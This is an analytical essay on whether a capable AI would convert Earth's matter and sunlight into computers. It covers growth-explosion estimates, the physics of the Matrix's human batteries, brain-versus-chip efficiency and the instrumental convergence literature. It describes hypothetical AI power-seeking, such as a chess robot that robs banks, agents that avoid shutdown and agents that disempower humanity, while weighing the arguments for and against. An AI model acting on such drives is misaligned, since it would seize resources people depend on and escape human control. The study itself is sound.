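An industrial economy already copies itself without molecular machines, using people for the work its machines cannot do. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how AI could speed this up in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then run robot factories that could double about once a year, and eventually develop nanotechnology that might copy itself in days or weeks.

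Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tested the yearly figure against US government tables showing what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder replaced human workers with robots and computers, assumed that the economy reinvested everything it made, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. At that rate, the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and because extra factories are no use without extra workers.

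The start would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made only 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world also makes only enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year within three years if demand suddenly soared. Their estimate assumes that people still run the factories and excludes the effect of robots helping to build more robots.

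Better designs could make later doublings much faster. A companion essay to Binder's, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, describes a solar panel as thin as the plastic sheeting on farm fields, weighing about 100 grams per square metre and designed to last one year. Without storage or long power lines, such a system would take about two days to generate the energy used to make it, compared with about a year for today's panels. After allowing for the factories and for delays in processing, the energy system could double every 9 to 23 days. Growing from humanity's present 18 terawatts to 6,000, which would require covering all the land on Earth with panels, takes 8.4 doublings. At that rate, this would take roughly two and a half to six and a half months.

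Tin supplies would run short well before that, at around 1,000 terawatts. The essay also concedes that robots and silicon chips, which have longer supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy does. A shortage of chips would directly limit how quickly computers could be built.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but does little to show how likely it is. Vinding doubts that it will happen, arguing in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that scientific progress has slowed and many technologies cannot become much more efficient. Vinding's points are limited objections to the yearly doubling, which assumes no new science beyond AI and robots that can do human work, but stronger objections to doubling in weeks.

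Even the slow version would not take long for chips. The world's AI chips weigh roughly 40,000 tonnes, assuming one kilogram per H100-equivalent. Using up the Earth's heat budget would take 3.3 × 10^14 kilograms of H100s, which the current stock would reach after 23 doublings. That would take 23 years at one doubling a year, or about 15 if the stock kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025.

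## Would human bodies be useful as batteries or processors?

A machine that could turn matter into computers might find some things more useful as they are. In Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and feed a simulated world into their brains. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The*, the machines farm people "as living batteries". Many viewers have rightly objected that people would make terrible batteries. They say the machines should have used people's brains as processors instead. Brains do compare well with present-day chips on energy use, but a machine would struggle to get them to do its work.

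### Did an early script use people as processors?

Fans often say that an early script had the machines using human brains for computing, and that studio executives changed this because they thought audiences wouldn't understand it. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, calls the story "persistent rumors", and *Animals in The Matrix* describes an online search that found no evidence for it. Screen Rant reports that the Wachowskis said they "originally had a different idea", but does not say what it was.

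A likelier source is "Goliath", a short story that Neil Gaiman wrote for the film's website after reading the script, according to the blog post *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* describes the comic version, in which people serve the machines as processor and memory. Some viewers also thought of the idea themselves. *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, a mailing-list post from ten days after the film opened in the United States, quotes a viewer who had already replaced the battery with "some kind of handy processor". The reply compares the film with Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, in which AIs secretly use human brains for computing.

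In the 2021 sequel, *The Matrix Resurrections*, the machines still use humans as batteries. Its plot depends on a power shortage among the machines after people start leaving the pods.

### Body heat

In the film, the rebel leader Morpheus claims that each person produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and also gives off 25,000 BTUs of heat. A voltage alone doesn't determine how much energy is available. Morpheus gives no time period for the heat, but 25,000 BTUs a day would be about 300 watts. Wheeler quotes a more realistic 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or 73 to 122 watts.

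A resting body gives off about 100 watts, and all of it comes from food. To turn that heat into electricity, an engine has to run between the body at 310 K and its surroundings. In a room at 293 K, even a perfect engine could convert at most

1 − 293/310 = 5.5%

of the heat, or 5.5 watts per person. Real devices do much worse. Wheeler mentions one from the University of Colorado Boulder that people wear on the skin, and its output suits a watch.

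Burning the food in an ordinary power station, at about 40% efficiency, would yield 40 watts, seven times as much as the perfect engine. Muscles are better than body heat, but Wheeler puts their efficiency at only about 25%, and they deliver power only while the person is working. In surroundings at −20 °C, the engine's maximum efficiency would rise to only 18%, and the machines would have to keep the people from freezing.

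The film's machines feed the dead to the living, which doesn't solve the problem. An average body, counting children, contains perhaps 10 kilograms of fat and 8 or 9 of protein, which together hold about 600 megajoules of chemical energy. That would feed one living person for about ten weeks.

All eight billion people together give off about 800 gigawatts of heat, roughly 4% of the world's energy use. Perfect engines could turn this into 44 gigawatts of electricity, slightly less than the world's data centres used in 2024, but the people would need 800 gigawatts of food. Burning the bodies would release a one-time total of about 5 × 10^18 joules, which the world uses in three days and the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 40 seconds.

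Morpheus adds that the machines combined body heat with "a form of fusion". Fusing the deuterium in a human body could release several hundred times the body's chemical energy, but a similar weight of seawater could release as much, and the oceans weigh billions of times as much as all the people. Wheeler concludes that the machines could have run on fusion alone, and suggests that they kept people as batteries only because their laws required them to kill anyone without a purpose.

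### How brains compare with chips

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. The method Carlsmith trusts most starts by counting signals:

1. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
2. Each synapse receives a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so there are 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in all.
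3. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, a computer needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Heat provides a rough check on the upper end. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that this power allows at most 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second at body temperature.

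*Energetics of the brain and AI*, a post on Sandberg's blog, gives a simple account of where the brain's 20 watts go. About 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and use 10^-10 joules each time, which makes 10 watts. The other 10 watts go to 10^15 synapses, which each pass one signal a second using 10^-14 joules. An H100 uses about 70 times as much energy for one FLOP as a synapse uses to pass one signal.

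An H100 performs 10^15 FLOPs per second, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, but draws 700 watts. The comparison of total computing power uses 2 to 4 × 10^22 FLOPs per second for all the world's AI chips.

| Estimate for one brain (FLOPs per second) | FLOPs per joule | Efficiency compared with an H100 | All human brains compared with all AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | About a third | 2 to 4 times |
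| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times | 200 to 400 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times | 20,000 to 40,000 times |

On the central estimate, all human brains together still have far more computing power than all AI chips. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, the chips would catch up in about five years.

The Sandberg post quotes a much higher estimate from the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who argued that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOPs per second, one H100 is fast enough, though it would also need enough memory and the right software. Even 10^21 would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts, about what a large data centre uses.

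The brain's efficiency advantage over an H100 falls from 35 times to 7 times on the central estimate when the body's full 100 watts are counted. Growing food reduces it further. Crops store at best about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so a person needs at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight, while solar panels with 20% efficiency could run an H100 on 3.5 kilowatts. Per watt of sunlight, the chip therefore does about three times as much computation as the person on the central estimate. The person would be more efficient if the brain performs more than about 3 × 10^15 FLOPs per second, which is well within Carlsmith's range.

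Chips could also still improve. Ho and colleagues' limit for ordinary transistors is about six times the central estimate for the brain, before counting the rest of the body.

### Why brains would be hard to use

Carlsmith estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. These estimates do not mean that anyone could use a brain to do 10^15 sums a second. Most people need several seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers. In the Sandberg post's example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time.

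A machine would have to change the connections between neurons to use the same brain tissue for other work, and nobody knows how to load a program into a brain. People can learn new jobs, but this can take years, and each person has to learn separately. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model onto as many chips as it likes.

Brains are also slow, because neurons typically fire only a few times a second and their signals travel slowly. A brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once, but that doesn't help with a job whose steps must be done in order. The machines wouldn't gain much storage either. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound of about 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each, or about 60 terabytes. Two large hard drives weigh about as much as a brain and can hold more.

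### Ten bits per second

People are also slow to output answers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares measurements of how quickly people process information in different tasks. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

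In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder took it in within roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Finger speed doesn't set this rate, because the time covers only studying the cube. Rates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

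At 10 bits per second each, everyone in the world together would produce 80 gigabits per second. A single H100 can read data from its memory more than 300 times as fast. The film's arrangement looks even worse, because the machines also have to supply a convincing world. Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, so the machines might send each person 100 million bits for every bit they got back.

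The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure of 10 bits would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of muscles, but found the case for conscious tasks strong. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only choices that change the result of a task, such as which key to press, but not how hard to press it.

Caltech's summary of the study suggests that people connected to a computer by wires in the brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. That is plausible if the person has to decide what to send. But Zheng and Meister also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, so a machine that could somehow read all 86 billion neurons might collect nearly 10^12 bits per second. Most of those signals would concern the brain's own tasks, such as moving the eyes or keeping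 the body upright, and the machine would still need a way to make them represent something else.

A low output can still be useful. A good chess move takes only a few bits to write down, and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one, even if someone spent a year working it out. If people could do something that machines could not, a few bits a second might be worth having. The machines would then have reason to keep people as experts, with their education and mental abilities intact, rather than use their brains as spare processors.

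### Computers made of living neurons

Computing with human neurons doesn't require a human body, because the neurons can be grown separately. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells a computer called the CL1 that has 800,000 human neurons on a silicon chip. According to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, the company makes the neurons from donated adult skin or blood cells. Software can send signals to the cells and receive their response in under a millisecond, and a built-in life-support system keeps them alive for up to six months.

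An earlier version, DishBrain, learned to play the video game Pong in 2022. According to All About Industries, the cells received electrical signals indicating where the ball and paddle were. They then received a predictable or unpredictable signal, depending on how they had played, and gradually got better at hitting the ball. They still missed nearly as many balls as they hit, but they did better than cells that received no feedback. Neurons have therefore been taught a task chosen by somebody else, though a very simple one.

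The CL1 costs $35,000, according to TechRadar's *A breakthrough in computing*, and has about 1/100,000 as many neurons as a human brain. If its neurons computed as well as those in a brain, a generous assumption for cells in a dish, it would perform the equivalent of about 10^10 FLOPs per second by Carlsmith's central estimate. An H100 costs roughly the same and performs 100,000 times as many.

Tarre (2026), in *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant*, reports that customers can also use the cells over the internet. The company has opened a small data centre in Melbourne and is building another in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026), the technology is years or decades away from competing with ordinary chips. For now, the CL1's main use is studying how neurons learn and respond to their surroundings.

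### Hands, atoms and land

For a while, the most useful part of a human body might be its hands, because humanoid robots are still scarce. Hands would become less useful as robots became cheaper and more capable.

A body that is useless as a machine still contains useful atoms, but not many. The world's people contain about 7 × 10^10 kilograms of carbon, which is less than coal miners dig up in a week and about a billionth of what is accessible in the Earth's rocks and living things. That is nearly 200 times the carbon needed to build enough rod logic to use up the planet's heat budget, but a builder could get the same amount from a coal mine without anyone objecting.

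The land and sunlight that people depend on would be far more useful to a machine than their bodies. Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, or roughly 6,000 square metres for each person, most of it pasture. Solar panels covering that much land would generate an average of about 200 kilowatts, or 2,000 times the heat given off by the person it feeds.

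## Would more computation serve almost any goal?

One reason a machine might take the land and sunlight that people depend on is to run more computers. It need not want computing power for its own sake. Philosophers distinguish an agent's *final goals*, which it wants for their own sake, from its *instrumental goals*, which it wants because they help it to get something else. Computing power could be an instrumental goal even for an agent whose final goal has nothing to do with computers. To conclude that almost any sufficiently capable agent would convert the Earth, though, we need four premises:

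1. More computation leads to better plans for most final goals.
2. Plans keep improving even when the agent already has much of a planet to compute with.
3. The improvement is worth more to the agent than the time, energy and material that the conversion takes.
4. Nothing else the agent wants rules the conversion out.

### A chess robot that robs banks

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It needs computing power to search for moves and money for books and tutors, so it has a reason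 to break into computers and rob banks. He had already extended the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) to space, time, matter and energy, which would help with almost any goal.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" limits how much computation an agent would want. An agent should divide its resources so that adding a little more to any use would do the same amount of good. A robot that already wins every game would gain more from extra boards and opponents than from extra processors. It might still want the whole Earth, but it would not turn all of it into computers.

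Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as resources and greater intelligence, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and a young sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. He expected intelligence to be most valuable to an agent with fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

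Bostrom also argued that an agent might want the resources of other stars even if it cared only about its home planet. It could use them to build defences, or computers to work out better ways to use the planet. Expanding with self-copying space probes would take so few resources that it could be worthwhile even with "steeply declining returns". His case for computing on a vast scale therefore depends more on expansion needing few resources than on it bringing large benefits.

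### A proof about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and its actions in each region can consume or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered an agent that does not care what happens in one region. They proved that if the agent can get more resources out of the region than it puts in, and the surplus would allow a better result elsewhere, every best strategy involves taking resources from the region. An agent that does care about the region still takes its resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

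They illustrate this with a universe made of rows of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which turns it into an X for good and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If it wants 1s in region B and does not care about region A, three digits in each region might change like this:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| End | X X X | 1 1 1 |

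The agent exploits a region where people live unless doing so uses more resources than it yields, even if other regions contain far more energy.

The proof covers resources in general, and we can learn little from it about computers. The agent in the proof always knows its best strategy, so it gains nothing from thinking longer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that explaining why an agent would want computing power requires a model of agents with limited reasoning. Still, it hardly matters to the people in region A whether the agent uses their matter for processors or for something else.

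### What "most goals" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which choices are best for the largest number of goals. It describes the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and assumes that the agent always acts to maximize total reward.

Suppose, for example, that a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle in corner A or corner B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, corner A and corner B. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them and one of the corners has it in the other four, so most assignments favour entering the room.

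Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one action leads to all the options that a second action leads to, or to an exact copy of them with different states, then the first action is best under at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states. In many environments, it is therefore best under most reward functions to avoid shutdown and keep options open. The theorem is about perfect decisions, and Turner and colleagues did not extend it to the behaviour that real AI systems learn, which they left for future work. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

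One definition of an agent's power is roughly the average reward it could obtain if we did not know which rewards it cared about. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one option gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. With n options, the average is n/(n + 1). A second option therefore adds 0.17, while the 1,001st adds about a millionth. In this simple case, more options always help, but almost all the benefit comes from the first few.

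### Useful to have, or worth taking?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome and two others are coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own. If we draw the agent's liking for every outcome from the same bell curve, the guaranteed act is best 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random values, so it is less likely to be extremely high.

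Gallow also found biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. Resources usually do leave an agent with more choices later, but taking them from people might not. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off some options because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

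Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that AI agents are likely to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

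He also challenges the counting of rewards in Turner and colleagues' theorem. His example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there, so designers could make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

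This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the idea that resources are useful, because extra matter and energy let an agent do things that differ in ways it might care about.

Thorstad adds that training does not assign values at random. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and its answer was no. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. But his general point is sound, since nobody sets an AI's goals by choosing rewards at random.

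### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proved that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the better position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

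Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, although Tarsney admits that treating them like this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then the best choice depends on the goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of power:

| | Rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely | Raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the rest at about 8% each |
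|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if only one outcome is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Chance of success if only one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the first kind of power, and agents that are hard to please prefer the second. Tarsney proved that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict the choices of all such agents.

He thinks the argument is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent that could convert the Earth into computers against everyone's wishes would already be close to that. It would probably have sought power along the way, but it would have less to gain from more power.

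### What a planet's worth of computing adds

None of these theorems measures how much better a plan becomes when an agent can think for longer. That depends on what the agent is computing. Here is what 10^30 times as much computation would add in four cases:

| Task | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices | About 100 more choices |
| Trying every line of play in chess, with 35 legal moves per position | About 19 more moves of lookahead, counting both players' moves |
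| Simulating the atmosphere | A grid about 30 million times finer |
| Running simulated minds | 10^30 times as many |

Exhaustive search gains little from faster computers because each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. If a machine covered the Earth's surface and erased a bit at every step, heat would limit it to about 8 × 10^37 operations per second at 300 K, roughly three trillion times the present rate of all the world's AI chips. It could search about 41 more choices than today's chips could in the same time. A reversible machine could add more, but each doubling of its speed would add only one.

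Making a simulation finer can also stop improving its predictions. Halving the spacing of a weather grid takes about 16 times as much computation, because there are eight times as many cells and the time steps must be half as long. But small measurement errors grow from day to day, so beyond about two weeks even a very fine grid hardly improves the forecast. To do better, the agent would need better measurements as well as more computers.

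Most useful computing uses better methods than exhaustive search, and AI research gives some idea of how much these methods gain from extra computation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to how well they predicted text. In that formula, each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable error. The unavoidable error remains however much computing is used, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

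If the formula held, a trillionfold increase in computation would remove nearly 99% of the avoidable error, but training would need about a million times as much text. Better prediction is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a small improvement can give a model a valuable new ability. Still, the gains in prediction shrink as computation grows, and they depend on data that more processors do not automatically provide.

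More computation can also help after a model has been trained. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) let a model try real programming problems repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The extra attempts were useful because automatic tests could identify a correct answer. On tasks without such tests, common ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

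The LessWrong post *Prediction* makes a much stronger claim, that any AI beyond human control will probably turn the Earth's surface into a giant computer. Its author sees no upper limit to the usefulness of intelligence, and gives calculating pi and predicting the future as tasks that can always use more computation. One commenter objected that even a very clever chess player will lose to a human master if given a large enough handicap. Another thought that a huge computer might endanger its owner, since part of it could malfunction and rebel. The author suggested double-checking everything, which would take even more computers.

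### Goals made of computation, and goals that only use it

Some final goals consist of computation. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, one of Bostrom's examples, always gains from more hardware. If it also wants to keep the digits, an Earth that stored one bit per atom could hold about 3 × 10^49 of them.

The same is true of an agent that wants to run as many minds as possible. If one mind takes 10^15 FLOPs per second, or about 10^18 operations per second, the heat-limited machine on the Earth's surface could run 8 × 10^19 minds, ten billion times the present human population. Twice as much computation would allow twice as many. For goals like these, more computation is certainly still useful at planetary scale.

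For most goals, computation is only a tool. For example, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose goal is for the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. It could make the matter in its computers into paperclips, so it should keep computing only while better plans are likely to make up for the delay in doing so.

*Prediction* concludes that an agent of this kind might improve its intelligence for millions or even billions of years before making anything, because better technology might let it reach more of the universe and it could never be certain that it had no rival somewhere in space. This argument assumes a very patient agent. When a commenter pointed out that an AI might value later results less, the author replied that the universe is so much larger than the Earth that even an impatient agent would wait for a while.

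An agent that valued each year's results half as much as the previous year's would never gain from waiting more than about 93 years to collect more matter. The observable universe contains roughly 10^28 times as much ordinary matter as the Earth, and 93 halvings cancel a factor of that size. With a discount of 1% a year, the longest useful wait would be about 6,500 years. Even light leaving the Earth would still be well inside our galaxy by then, so the agent could not have collected most of that matter.

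An impatient agent might still expand. Bostrom points out that it would give less weight to the resources needed to launch a probe in the distant future, just as it would to the benefits. It would spend less time planning, but it might start using the Earth sooner.

### Can an agent ever have enough?

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom argued that even an agent with such a goal could have reason to want a planet, because it could never be completely sure it had succeeded. It could count the paperclips again, check that each met the specification, and then test its own tests. If acquiring extra resources had no downside for the agent, it would keep acquiring them for ever smaller gains in confidence.

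Suppose the agent starts out 99.9% sure of success, and each round of checks cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. After seven rounds, that chance is one in ten billion, so all further checks can improve the chance of success by at most that much. An agent that cared even a billionth as much about leaving the Earth alone as about its paperclips would then stop.

The calculation assumes that repeated checks keep reducing the doubt. They may not help much if the agent suspects that its sensors are faulty or that somebody will steal the paperclips. The agent might then think it more worthwhile to build defences than to count again. Bostrom's reply works for an agent that has nothing better to do with the planet and does not value leaving it as it is, but even a weak preference can outweigh the benefit of more checking.

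Designers could also build an agent that accepts any plan good enough to pass some threshold, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would make the agent safe, because it could easily pass the threshold by building a second, more ambitious agent that might not stop there.

A few final goals would give an agent a direct reason not to seek more computation. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of wanting to use as few resources as possible and wanting to be as unintelligent as possible. More ordinary values could have a similar effect. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival countries.

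A little concern may not be enough, though. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent spares the region it cares about only if it would lose more by damaging that region than it would gain elsewhere. An agent that wants as many minds as possible could gain so much from the Earth's matter that a faint concern for people would not stop it, while the same concern could easily stop the agent with 32 paperclips.

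### The machine that wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it, the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. Turner and colleagues add that it might also consume the people on Earth.

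In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. All the world's AI chips weigh less than one part in 10^17 of the Earth, so the proof used at most a tiny fraction of the planet's matter.

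Finding that proof took good ideas about where to look, and no possible increase in hardware could have replaced them. Five days after the release, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, and computer checks confirmed it too, as Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If writing each line had involved only a single yes-or-no choice, trying every possibility would have meant checking 2^76,000 combinations. An Earth converted entirely into light and working at Lloyd's limit for 10 billion years could try about 2^309.

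Computing power still helped produce those ideas, since training Claude took a great deal of it. Minsky's machine also would not have known in advance how much computing power it needed. If its methods kept failing, more computers might have seemed the best use of whatever resources it could get. Claude was working with a mathematician and had no means of taking over the Earth, so we can't infer from its success what a more powerful agent with no other goal would have done.

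The hypothesis also turned out to be provable. Some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. A machine that had to prove one of these from its axioms would never finish, and unless it discovered that the task was impossible, a larger computer could always appear to improve its chances.
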